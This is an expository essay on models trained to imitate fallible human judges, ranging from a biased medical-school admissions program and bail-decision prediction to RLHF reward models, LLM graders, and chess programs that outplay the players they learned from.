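The school's administrators took the high agreement as proof that the program could replace the selectors, but it was poor evidence of fairness. In the example, a program that scored merit alone would still have correlated at between .86 and .91 with the panel. The biased program's correlation is higher, so repeatedly adjusting a program to agree with a biased panel will tend to introduce the bias.

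IEEE Spectrum describes the same result differently, saying that the program and the panel agreed 90% to 95% of the time. If that refers to decisions about interviews, it is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that rejected everybody would have agreed with the panel in about 75% of cases. With 2,000 applicants a year, that rate also means 100 to 200 disagreements annually.

### A penalty that anyone could look up

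One advantage of the program over the panel was that people could read it. An assessor who passes over an applicant with a foreign name can point to a dull personal statement, and may sincerely believe that this was the reason. An investigator could check the program for bias by looking for a rule that penalized foreign names, or by entering the same form twice with different surnames and comparing the scores. The second test would be hard to run on assessors, since they might recognize the form, and a single difference between two readings could be noise.

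IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time and that St George's was caught only because it had written its biases into a program. Some evidence supports this. At St George's, 12% of students had non-European names, more than at most London medical schools and well above the 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found this "more worrying than reassuring", because it raised the question of what the other schools were doing. The Independent later reported two surveys of medical school admissions. One found that white students were up to five times as likely to get a place as British students from ethnic minorities with similar A-level grades, and the other found that they were about one and a half times as likely on average.

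Surveys like these can therefore detect bias in human selectors, but they need many applicants and good data on their qualifications, and they don't identify the assessor or the habit responsible. The percentage of minority students at a school isn't enough. A school where 12% of students have non-European names may be discriminating heavily if such applicants make up 25% of the total, and not at all if they make up 12%. Nobody could calculate the share of applicants, because the national application form had no question about ethnic origin. The commission recommended adding one. (Lowry and Macpherson remark on the irony that protecting minority applicants meant asking them to identify themselves.)

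The argument for a written formula also depends on somebody reading it. At St George's, many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and many regarded the machine as beyond question. The commission criticized those who did know what it contained for failing to report the bias. The program had chosen all the interviewees for about four years before Burke and Collier went to the commission. The commission wanted everyone involved in selection to find out what such a program contains, and it wanted no one to have sole responsibility for any stage.

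When an analyst removes a known penalty from a formula, the order of the steps matters. Suppose that a panel takes 15 points off for a non-European name and ignores birthplace, and that 80% of applicants born abroad have such a name, compared with 10% of those born in Britain. If the analyst hides the names and fits a formula to the panel's scores using birthplace and exam results, the formula will take about 15 × (.80 − .10), or 10.5, points off everyone born abroad, because birthplace is correlated with the missing names. (This assumes that birthplace is unrelated to exam results.) The analyst does better to include the names in the fitting, so that the formula assigns the whole penalty to them, and then set their weight to zero.

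This works only for a bias that somebody has thought of and recorded as a cue. It also leaves the panel's other mistakes in place, such as any tendency to overrate hobbies or headmasters' praise.

### Who would have come back to court

The alternative is to fit a formula to outcomes, as in the studies that Meehl collected. But when officials choose whom to admit or release, they also determine which outcomes can be observed. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem using bail decisions in New York City.

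After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for the trial. American judges make millions of these decisions a year. The decisions are a good test because they are supposed to depend on a prediction. New York law required judges to consider the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, and court records show which defendants failed to return. Kleinberg and colleagues had data on 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They trained a program to predict failure to appear from each defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. The judges had the same information and could also see the defendant and hear the lawyers.

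The records don't show whether the defendants whom judges jailed would have skipped court, because they had no chance to. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. Judges may be reacting to something that the file leaves out, so released defendants with similar files may be a poor guide to how the jailed ones would have behaved. This wouldn't be a problem if judges jailed people at random.

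In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants with identical files, the judge notices that 60 have relatives in the courtroom and releases them. Of those 60, 6 miss their court date. The judge jails the other 40, of whom 16 would have missed theirs. A program trained on outcomes has data only on the people released, so it gives everyone with this file a 10% risk. The judge then appears to have jailed 40 low-risk people for no reason. If the court followed the program and released all 100, 22 would fail to appear.

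Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by using differences between judges. Some judges release many more defendants than others, and the court assigns cases to them more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar people. Suppose that a lenient judge releases 80 defendants out of 100, of whom 12 fail to appear, and a strict judge releases 70 out of 100, of whom 9 fail to appear. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 80, whose outcomes they know, and let the program pick 10 of them to jail. If 5 of those 10 were among the people who failed to appear, 7 failures remain among the 70 whom the program would release, compared with the strict judge's 9. Both jailed 30 people out of 100, and the program chose better. (These numbers are invented to show the method.)

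This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released. But it tests only how well the program chooses additional defendants to jail beyond those the lenient judges jailed. It can't show what would happen if the court released people whom even lenient judges jail.

In one simulation, the program reduced crime (here mainly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% compared with the judges while jailing the same number of people. It could instead reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These are the study's best-known figures, but they are less certain than the comparison between lenient and strict judges. The program would release some defendants whom the judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate those defendants' outcomes from similar defendants who were released.

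One finding doesn't depend on that estimate. The judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the program ranked in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear and 62.7% were arrested again. If the judges had had good private reasons for releasing them, those defendants would have turned out much safer than the program predicted from their files.

Judges could also reasonably depart from a ranking by risk of missing court if they worried most about violence or about jailing too many members of one group. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found that the simulated policy reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and that it could do so while reducing racial disparities in jailing. These simulations on past cases don't show how judges would have responded to the program's advice. They might have ignored it in the cases where it was most useful.

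### A model of the bail judges

Kleinberg and colleagues also modeled the judges, as Goldberg had modeled the psychologists. They trained a second program on the judges' past decisions, without using outcomes, to predict whether a judge would release a defendant. The decisions of this "predicted judge" were better than those of the real judges.

In terms of the lens model equation, the real judges' departures from their own usual practice did more harm than good. Something outside the file must have prompted these departures. It could have been useful information, like the relatives in my courtroom example, or it could have been the defendant's appearance or the judge's mood, but on balance it had the effect of noise. This extends Goldberg's result from ratings of questionnaires in a research study to decisions that sent people to jail, made by experienced officials who had more information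 than the model.

The program trained on outcomes did even better than the one trained on the judges' decisions. The difference comes from what the judges as a group got wrong about the file, which a model of their decisions reproduces. It can't come from noise, because both programs are perfectly consistent. The best weighted sum beat the model of Goldberg's 29 psychologists because that model also reproduced the errors its judges shared.

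A model of decisions has the advantage over a model of outcomes that no cases are missing, because judges' decisions are on record even for the people they jailed. In the example above, judges jail 40% of the 100 defendants with identical files, and 10% of those released fail to appear. If judges jail only 5% of defendants with another type of file, and 10% of those released also fail to appear, a program trained on outcomes rates the two types as equally risky. A model of the judges' decisions correctly rates the first type as riskier because judges jail more of them. The model has no information about defendants' relatives, but the judges' decisions partly reflect what they saw. A high jailing rate can just as easily reflect prejudice, though. At St George's, the low rate of interviews among people with foreign names was evidence about the panel rather than the applicants.

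Outcome data can show which it is, even when incomplete. In the example with merit and bias, the consistent model selects people from the penalized group for interview only if their merit is high enough to overcome the penalty. Their average merit is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.1 for interviewees from the favoured group. A medical school that kept its students' exam results could check whether it had held one group to a higher standard by comparing students from each group who had only just got in. It couldn't rely on the averages for all students, because these could also differ if one group of applicants were stronger overall.

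Outcomes can also reflect officials' opinions. Whether a defendant is arrested again depends partly on where the police patrol, so a program trained to predict arrests may predict policing as well as crime. Failure to appear depends less on officials' opinions, because the court calls everyone who has a court date.

### Simple rules and secret ones

Three years later, in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, two of the researchers looked at how algorithms have fared in the criminal justice system, where they are already widely used, for lessons about other fields (Ludwig and Mullainathan 2021). They see a role for economists and other social scientists in improving how these tools are built. That fits the bail study, in which training the program took less ingenuity than working out what would have happened to the jailed defendants if they had been released.

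Training a program on outcomes doesn't guarantee that it predicts well. *Psychological AI*, which argues for building ideas from human psychology into algorithms, sharply criticizes COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk using more than 130 variables. American courts have consulted COMPAS for more than a million defendants, yet it predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. This suggests that most of the variables add very little, but it doesn't show that judges would predict as well as COMPAS, because the workers were not judges.

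The same article describes a method called select-regress-and-round for predicting who will fail to appear in court. An analyst selects a few cues, fits weights to them by regression, and then rounds the weights. Rounding makes the weights less precise but is meant to improve predictions for new cases, much as Dawes found that equal weights could beat fitted ones when the sample was small. It also makes the formula simple enough that a defence lawyer could add up the score by hand and see how much each fact about the client contributed. This is impossible with COMPAS because the company keeps its formula secret.

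## Reward models compared with the individual raters they learn from

Chatbot developers fit a reward model to raters' choices between pairs of answers. They rarely have anything like the court records in the bail study.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual design of a reward model. Developers add a small layer to a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of text. The language model turns a request and an answer into a long list of numbers, and the added layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a single score. The score is a weighted sum, like the ones Goldberg fitted to psychologists' ratings, except that training changes the cues (here, the list of numbers) as well as the weights.

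### From choices to scores

Raters choose between answers instead of scoring them, so the fitting needs a rule that connects scores with choices. Most developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*A and *r*B, then

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's score is 1 point higher and to 88% if it is 2 points higher. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them.

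For each comparison, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. Training adjusts the network to make the average loss as small as possible, which is the same as making the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under the model.

Suppose ten raters judge the same pair and seven choose A. Each vote for A raises A's score relative to B's by an amount proportional to 1 − P, where P is the model's predicted probability that a rater chooses A. Each vote for B lowers it by an amount proportional to P. These changes balance when 7 × (1 − P) = 3 × P, which gives P = 0.7 and puts A ahead by 0.85. If the three votes for B were lapses, they shrank A's lead without reversing it. More careful raters might have split nine to one, which would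 put A ahead by 2.2.

Developers often have only one rating per pair. The network then averages across pairs it treats as similar, so if a rater misreads one good answer, other choices about similar answers outweigh the mistake. This fails if the network memorizes each choice, including the mistakes. A model with 11 weights, like Goldberg's, could not have memorized 861 ratings, but a network with billions of weights can memorize a great deal. Lambert notes that developers usually train on the comparisons only once, to avoid fitting them too closely.

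Comparisons of answers to the same request also overlap. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, raters ranked four to nine answers to each request, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. According to Lambert, treating these pairs as separate pieces of evidence made the reward model fit individual requests too closely, so the researchers averaged all the pairs from one request into a single update.

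In 2026 developers use two other kinds of grader alongside reward models. If a program can check an answer, as with arithmetic or computer code, developers can train on the result. Lambert calls this the newest of the main training methods. Like Meehl's formulas, it depends on outcomes instead of opinions. If no program can check the answer, developers can prompt a general-purpose language model to compare two answers. Many now use such LLM graders to produce preference data and to evaluate finished systems, though Lambert reports that they tend to do worse than reward models on tests designed for reward models. He says training on human preferences mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify.

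Automated graders are especially attractive when raters are expensive. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. Few outside researchers could hire such people to grade every new model, so OpenAI published 220 of the tasks along with an automated grading service. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) had earlier provided a framework that simulates human feedback so that researchers can study methods that learn from it.

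### When five raters are worse than one

One reason to expect a reward model to beat its individual raters is that a majority vote can be more accurate than a single voter. If five raters each pick the better of two answers 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. This is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three (31%), four (36%) or all five (17%) of them are right.

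If some feature of the worse answer misleads people, so that each rater is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation shows that a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

| Number of raters | Ordinary pairs | Misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

A reward model fitted to many choices about misleading pairs would score the better answer about 0.4 points below the worse one. More labels would make that estimate more precise but would not correct the ranking.

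Real data contain both kinds of pairs. If one pair in five is misleading, a single rater is right on 64% of all pairs, a majority of five on 73%, and a very large panel on 80%. Because overall accuracy improves, a developer could easily miss that the very large panel, which is right on every ordinary pair, now gets every misleading pair wrong.

### Three sources of improvement

A reward model could improve on an individual rater by averaging out that rater's lapses, by averaging across different raters, or by using what the network learned before it was trained on any ratings. The first corresponds to Goldberg's model of a single psychologist, and the second to his composite judge.

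Suppose a rater judges 100 pairs of answers. Her standards favor the better answer in 80 pairs. They favor the worse one in 10 because of a quirk of her own, and in another 10 because of a misconception all the raters share. She also slips one time in five and picks the answer her standards don't favor. She therefore gets 64 of the first 80 right and 4 of the other 20 right by accident, for a total of 68. A perfect model of her standards would never slip and would get 80. A perfect model of a large group of raters with different quirks would get 90, but it would still get the last 10 wrong because it would reproduce their shared misconception.

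Goldberg's results improved in the same order, and the best weighting of the same test scores was much more accurate than even the model of all 29 psychologists. A reward model usually achieves the first two gains at once, because developers fit it to all the raters' choices together.

The third gain has no counterpart in Goldberg's study, because his formulas contained only 11 scores and their weights. A network that can already distinguish an accurate summary from a garbled one needs fewer examples of raters' choices to learn that they prefer accuracy. This helps it approach 90 with a limited number of labels. The gain does not protect against the shared misconception, because training rewards the network for reproducing whatever the raters chose.

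### How often raters, panels and models agree

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) measured how well a reward model can stand in for its raters. The raters read Reddit posts and chose the better of two short summaries. The researchers collected about 65,000 comparisons, fitted reward models of several sizes, and judged some of the pairs themselves.

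The table gives the percentage of pairs on which two judges picked the same summary. Guessing would give 50%. The panel's verdict combines the choices of at least three raters.

| | One rater | Panel of raters | One researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 69% | 74% | 78% |
| Panel of raters | 74% | – | 84% |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion weights | 71% | 73% | 78% |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion weights | 66% | 71% | 72% |

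The larger reward model learned from the whole group of raters, so it could have averaged out their individual quirks as well as their lapses, but it agreed with the researchers only as often as a single rater did. The panel agreed with them more often than either, though its lead over the model may be partly luck, because both figures have standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points. Goldberg's composite judge also did slightly better than the model of it.

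One reason may be that a reward model adds mistakes of its own to those it learns from the raters. When Stiennon and colleagues compared a post's title with the same title repeated twice, the larger model scored the single title higher only 58% of the time. People would rarely hesitate over that choice. A formula with 11 weights can make few errors of this kind, so Goldberg could attribute most of his models' errors to the psychologists.

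The model's 71% agreement with a single rater is hard to interpret, because a model can agree with raters more than they agree with one another just by making fewer random errors. If each rater independently picks the better summary 70% of the time, two raters agree on 58% of pairs, because both are right on 49% and both are wrong on 9%. A model that is always right agrees with each rater on 70%.

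In general, if two raters agree at a rate *a*, no model can agree with a typical rater more often than

½ + √((*a* − ½) / 2)

If raters agree with each other on 69% of pairs, a reward model can agree with an individual rater on at most about 80% of them, and on fewer if some pairs are much harder than others. The panel reached 74%, so the reward model could probably have done somewhat better than 71%, but it could not have reached 95%.

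Combining raters helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. In the training data, single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three raters did so 77% of the time, compared with the 81% expected from independent errors. The raters therefore probably departed from the researchers' view in some of the same ways, although very hard pairs and the researchers' own mistakes would also lower the majority's agreement rate.

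Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one rating per pair and spent the savings on more pairs. They found that leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model. Choices that raters marked as uncertain were less useful than confident ones but still worth including. Both results make sense if fitting the reward model cancels much of the noise in the ratings, because a noisy rating then adds a little information and does no lasting harm.

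Stiennon and colleagues also ran a test that came close to having known answers. They asked raters to improve existing summaries with small edits. A separate group of people, who weren't told which version had been edited, preferred the edited one 84% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 83% of the time. On this test too, the model was about as good as a person, with no sign that removing the noise in raters' judgments had made it better.

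### What the network had already learned

Stiennon and colleagues separated the effect of the labels from the effect of the network by varying both. They trained seven reward models, with between 160 million and 13 billion weights, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the network raised it by about 1.8. If these averages hold across the whole range, going from the fewest comparisons to the most adds about 3 points, and going from the smallest network to the largest adds about 11. The larger networks were trained on the same human opinions about summaries, but had more capacity to use them and had learned more from ordinary text.

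The reward models also worked on a kind of text they had not been trained on. The larger one, trained only on Reddit posts, agreed with raters on 66.5% of comparisons between summaries of news articles, nearly as often as the raters agreed with each other (66.9%).

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, looked for this kind of knowledge inside LLM graders. They used LLMBar, a set of comparisons designed so that the answer that looks better on the surface is the worse one. Fifty graders agreed with the human labels only 46% of the time on average, even after the researchers cancelled out any bias toward the first or second answer. Mukherjee and Sitaram then fitted a probe, a small formula that predicted the human labels from the numbers inside the same graders, with an average accuracy of 85%. Some of that accuracy came from surface features such as length, but the probe still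 reached 69% after they removed the influence of nine such features, compared with 51% when they shuffled the labels.

A probe is much like a reward model whose network stays fixed, so that only the final weighted sum is fitted to human judgments. Mukherjee and Sitaram used the same 3,349 human labels to fit a probe with 41 adjustable numbers and to fully retrain a grader with about 24 billion. On 590 new pairs, the probe was right on 75%, the unmodified grader on 70% and the retrained grader on 66%. The result shows that a few thousand human choices can be enough to find a useful standard that the network already contains. It doesn't show that probes are better in general, because the retraining had not been tuned. These graders seem to resemble the experts Dawes described, who were better at picking out relevant information than at combining it.

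Probes gained only about one percentage point over the graders' own verdicts on a set of comparisons of chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness collected by the AI company Anthropic, and the true gain may have been zero. They gave no advantage on tasks where the grader scored a single answer against a rubric.

In MT-Bench, where people compare conversations with different chatbots, the best probes agreed with the human labels 76% of the time, while people agreed with each other only 65% of the time. If each label came from one person, a model could reach up to 77% agreement by the formula above, so 76% is what one would expect from a grader that had learned the raters' common standard and applied it consistently. Mukherjee and Sitaram similarly write that agreement between people does not set an upper bound on a probe's accuracy. The probes' higher agreement does not show that they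 judge better than people, because the common standard can include shared mistakes, and predicting those mistakes also raises agreement with the labels.

### Tests for replacing raters

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for deciding whether an LLM agrees with human raters closely enough to replace them. At least three people rate the same 50 to 100 items. For each person, the researchers check, item by item, whether that person or the LLM agrees better with the other people, counting ties for both. The LLM beats a person if its share of items is reliably higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the LLM's lower cost, and it passes if it beats at least half of the people. The paper suggests an allowance of 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for skilled workers and 10 for online crowdworkers.

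They tried six LLMs on ten sets of ratings, which ranged from restaurant reviews to photographs of skin lesions. With suitable prompting, at least one LLM passed on nine of the ten. The exception was MT-Bench, whose task is the one closest to a reward model's. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, matched the experts' majority on 68% of the MT-Bench comparisons, and pairs of experts matched each other on 66%, but GPT-4o with a plain prompt beat none of the three experts. (Only about two experts had rated each comparison, so "the others" usually meant one person, and the test had little to go on.)

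With an allowance of less than 5 points, the LLMs failed on nearly every set of ratings, and with more than 30 they passed on nearly every one. At the recommended settings, a pass means the LLM is not much worse than another rater, given what raters cost.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea for data in which different people rated different items. The procedure repeatedly draws a small panel of human ratings for each item, replaces one rating with the LLM's, and compares agreement within the mixed panel with agreement within the all-human panel. LLMs passed in about half of the real-data setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

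Under both tests, a grader scores higher by matching whatever the raters have in common. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible grader under their test always predicts the panel's majority vote or, for numerical scores, its average. That is a good definition of a replacement for the panel, but meeting it cannot show that the panel is right.

Suppose three raters share a misconception that makes them all wrong on 20 pairs out of 100, and each is independently right 90% of the time on the other 80. One rater is set aside, and a grader is compared with that rater on how well each agrees with the other two. A grader that is right on all 100 pairs does at least as well as the rater on about 80 pairs, while the rater does at least as well as the grader on about 94. The accurate grader therefore fails, even with a 10-point allowance. A grader that copies the majority, including its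 20 shared mistakes, passes because it does at least as well as the rater on all 100 pairs, while the rater does at least as well as this grader on about 93.

Calderon and colleagues also tried their test on simulated raters, and it gave sensible results. But the simulated raters made their mistakes independently, so shared error could not arise.

A grader can sometimes match a panel by giving most cases the panel's most common score. In one set of summaries, experts gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, a small LLM that also gave mostly top scores, passed the test for consistency, although its scores across all aspects of the summaries correlated at only .12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare scores more weight to prevent this.

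High agreement between people is also weaker evidence than it seems, because selecting raters and letting them confer can both raise it. Stiennon and colleagues kept raters who agreed with them often enough and dismissed the worst performers. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% to 80% of comparisons when they worked separately, and on about 95% after discussing them. Discussion can correct a careless reading, but it can also spread one person's opinion, and the 95% figure could result from either.

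Deciding who is right requires evidence from outside the panel, or at least a closer look at the cases. Stiennon and colleagues were surprised that their raters often preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the news site's published summary, which served as the reference. They examined 20 cases of strong preference. In 13, the published summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The reference summaries were flawed, and a grader that had learned to agree with them would have learned the wrong preferences.

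Calderon and colleagues recommend using a panel of experts wherever possible, because correct answers are often unavailable. When correct answers exist, their procedure can use them in place of the panel, which makes it a version of Meehl's comparison.

### When raters want different things

For many requests, raters can disagree without anyone being wrong. Lambert gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation the next day. One answer tells the user to practice, get some sleep and stop overthinking it, while the other begins with sympathy. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the blunt answer.

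If 70% of ratings favor a blunt answer over a sympathetic one, every rater may be wavering and choosing the blunt answer seven times out of ten, or 70% of raters may always want bluntness and 30% always want sympathy. In both cases, two different raters agree 58% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the blunt answer a reward 0.85 higher. Asking the same raters again would distinguish the two cases, because wavering raters would repeat their choice only 58% of the time and the others would always repeat it. Developers who collect only one rating per pair cannot make this check.

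*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that some disagreement among raters is stable. In the study, 32 trained raters made 4,200 judgments of chatbot answers, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and could answer "neutral". An LLM then predicted a rater's other judgments from up to eight examples of their earlier ones, in some versions along with the rater's spoken explanations. The best version was 9.9 percentage points more accurate than an LLM that had seen no examples. The explanations helped most, while records of how the rater had used the interface often made predictions worse.

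If raters disagreed only because of lapses, information about a particular rater would be no more useful than information about raters in general. The comparison with an LLM that saw no examples doesn't show whether this is so, because examples from any rater might have helped. Some of the stable differences between raters may also have little to do with values. The trait that carried over best from one task to the other was how often a person chose "neutral" (a correlation of .73, though only ten people had done both tasks). A person who often answers "neutral" may have a real view about when two answers are equally good, or may just be cautious.

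A reward model fitted to everyone's choices gives each answer one score, so the answer most people prefer always scores higher. In the example with the panicking user, a chatbot that learns to maximize the score will give everyone the blunt answer, including the 30% who would always have chosen sympathy. An erratic human grader would occasionally have rewarded a sympathetic answer. Removing noise at St George's similarly meant that a penalty determined the outcome of more applications, though that penalty was plainly unjust.

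The formula also counts every choice equally, no matter how much it matters to the rater. Suppose nine out of ten raters slightly prefer an answer with a joke, and the tenth finds the joke degrading. The answer with the joke scores 2.2 points higher, the same as if the nine had loved the joke and the tenth had merely been unamused. A large difference in score shows that most raters made the same choice. Developers who mistake it for a large difference in quality may overlook a serious objection.

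Calderon and colleagues discuss this problem for hate speech, where the one person who recognizes an offensive remark often belongs to the group it targets. Under a majority vote, that person's rating counts as an error. They suggest giving more weight to items that a single rater flags, or to raters from minority groups. With either change, somebody must decide whose judgment deserves the extra weight, and they cannot do so from the ratings alone.

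The choice of raters has similar consequences. Of the 21 raters who answered a survey by Stiennon and colleagues, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. The researchers accepted their own judgment as the standard for summaries of Reddit posts. They wrote that this would probably be inappropriate for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do, and that developers should then hire raters from the groups the technology affects.

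Hiring more varied raters doesn't help a minority much if a single score still averages everyone's preferences. Developers could fit a separate reward model to each group, or even to each person, so that blunt answers score higher for people who prefer bluntness and sympathetic answers score higher for people who prefer sympathy. But each model would have fewer choices to learn from, so less of the noise in those choices would average out, and a model of one person would reproduce that person's mistakes along with their values.

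## Chess players and weak supervisors: imitators tested against known answers

Developers usually can't check whether a reward model judges better than its raters, because they don't know which answers really are better. In chess, researchers can train a model to imitate ordinary players from records of their moves, then see whom it beats. Other researchers take questions with known answers and train a model on another model's guesses instead of those answers. In both cases the model learns only from fallible judgments, as a reward model does, but the researchers can check it against the truth, as Goldberg could with his psychiatric diagnoses.

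### Stronger than the players it copied

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained three programs to continue written records of chess games, drawn from about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. One program learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and the third up to 1500, all below the Lichess average of about 1525. The records gave the moves and the result but no ratings, and the programs never received the rules or a view of the board.

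Each program then played 300 games against Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, at three of its weaker settings. At their best, the 1000 and 1300 programs both played at roughly 1450 to 1500. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent scores about 93%, so the 1000 program should have beaten almost anyone it had learned from. The 1500 program did not exceed its cap.

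The programs played this well only when their temperature, the setting that controls how random their choices are, was very low. For each position, a program in effect gives every possible move a probability that reflects how often players chose it in similar positions. At temperature 1, it picks moves at random with those probabilities. At a lower temperature *τ*, it usually raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results to sum to 1, which makes likely moves even more likely. At 0.001, the lowest temperature that Zhang and colleagues tried, it nearly always picks the most likely move.

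Suppose two players contribute equally to the training data. In some position, each finds the good move 40% of the time, but they tend to make different mistakes.

| | Bad move A | Good move B | Bad move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Second player | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Program at temperature 1 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Program at temperature 0.5 | 26% | 47% | 26% |
| Program at temperature 0.1 | 5% | 90% | 5% |

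At temperature 1, the program finds the good move as often as the players do. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a perfect imitator's expected result is the average of its sources' results, so it can't beat the best of them. At a low temperature, the program almost always picks the move that is most common across both players. Here that is the good move, because the players' mistakes are split between different moves. If both players had chosen A 60% of the time, the program would almost always have picked A, and lowering the temperature would have cut its chance of finding the good move from 40% to almost zero.

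The vote can also consist of one player's many choices. If a player usually finds the best move and otherwise moves at random, a program trained on that player alone will beat the player when the program runs at a low temperature. This corresponds to Goldberg's model of one psychologist. A reward model has the same effect without a temperature setting if the developer always takes the higher-scoring answer.

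Zhang and colleagues analyzed the 1000 program's moves in 100 games. Compared with temperature 1, the lowest temperature raised the program's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 in some positions. The program chose the move Stockfish rated best 30% of the time, up from 23%. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from a few critical positions, where weak players blunder in different ways. The program's improvement at a lower temperature can't be explained by people losing games on time, though such losses could make a program look better than the players it copied.

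### Why the third program did not improve

Zhang and colleagues think that the games of players rated up to 1500 were not varied enough, because a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with added noise, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated player. They measured how much players' moves varied in about 3,000 common positions per set of games, and found less variation as the rating cap rose. They found a similar pattern in a simulation in which five judges each applied a randomly distorted version of the correct weights. A linear model trained on all five judges' verdicts beat the best judge when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

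However, all three programs reached about the same level, which could also mean that a fairly small network playing without a board can't get much beyond a rating of 1500. The measure of variety covered mostly openings and endgames, because positions in the middle of a game rarely recur.

Maia, another family of chess programs, helps to decide between these explanations. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) describe nine networks, each trained on 12 million games between players in one narrow rating band, with bands starting every 100 points from 1100 to 1900. Unlike Zhang's programs, Maia gets the position on the board. It predicts 46% to 53% of players' moves, and each network does best near its own band. Perfect prediction is impossible because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes, the same player may choose differently when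 a position comes up again. Networks from nearby bands predict the same move up to 79% of the time. They probably agree with each other more than with the players because they all leave out the players' lapses.

Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that all nine networks play above the level of their training data. They compare playing the 1100 network to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. The network's Lichess profile has shown ratings of 1432, 1513 and 1582 at three speeds of play, about 230 to 380 points above the top of its band. These ratings come from games against whoever chose to play it, so they aren't a controlled test. If even the networks trained on players rated 1500 to 1900 gain from averaging, such players still make many independent mistakes, which makes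 the limits of the network a more likely reason for the failure of Zhang's third program.

### Mistakes that the whole committee makes

Maia still makes many human mistakes. Anderson and colleagues show a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move, which the networks predict for players rated below about 1500. It is presumably the most popular move at those ratings, so a vote selects it. When a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) looked for known human biases, such as a preference for advancing over retreating, and found most of them in Maia's moves.

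Some mistakes are specific to one player. *Matilda* (2026) describes earlier attempts to adapt Maia to individuals. Retraining it on one person's games improved predictions of that person's moves by 4 to 5 percentage points, so players have stable habits. But this took at least 5,000 games, and with about 1,000, the general version often predicted better. (A newer method starts from similar players and needs only about 20 games.) Developers who want a separate reward model for each user would face the same shortage of data.

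### Sources that are usually wrong

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found that imitation can succeed even if every source is wrong most of the time. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, then simulated experts who each knew a random 20% of them and had false but plausible beliefs about the rest, such as the wrong country. After training on text from 100 of these experts, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completed more than 80% of the test sentences correctly at a low temperature. At temperature 1, it was right about as often as a single expert.

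On a typical question, about 20 of the 100 experts gave the right answer, which was enough for GPT-2 to learn it because the other 80 were split among many wrong ones. When raters compare two answers, there is only one wrong choice, so all the mistaken votes go to it. A reward model therefore needs most raters to be right about each kind of pair.

Abreu and colleagues call this effect skill denoising and note that it fails when people share misconceptions. A model may still do better than its sources through skill selection, if the people who write most about a subject are the ones who understand it. For example, many people may share a false belief about inheritance law, but lawyers write about the subject far more often, so the correct statement could still be the most common one in the training text. Raters, however, usually judge whatever pairs they are given, so a reward model would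 benefit in this way only if the developer sent legal answers to lawyers.

The last item in the taxonomy is skill generalization, in which a model combines facts from different people. If one person knows which town a painter was born in and another knows which country that town is in, a model trained on both may be able to name the painter's country of birth, although neither person could.

### Strong models trained by weak ones

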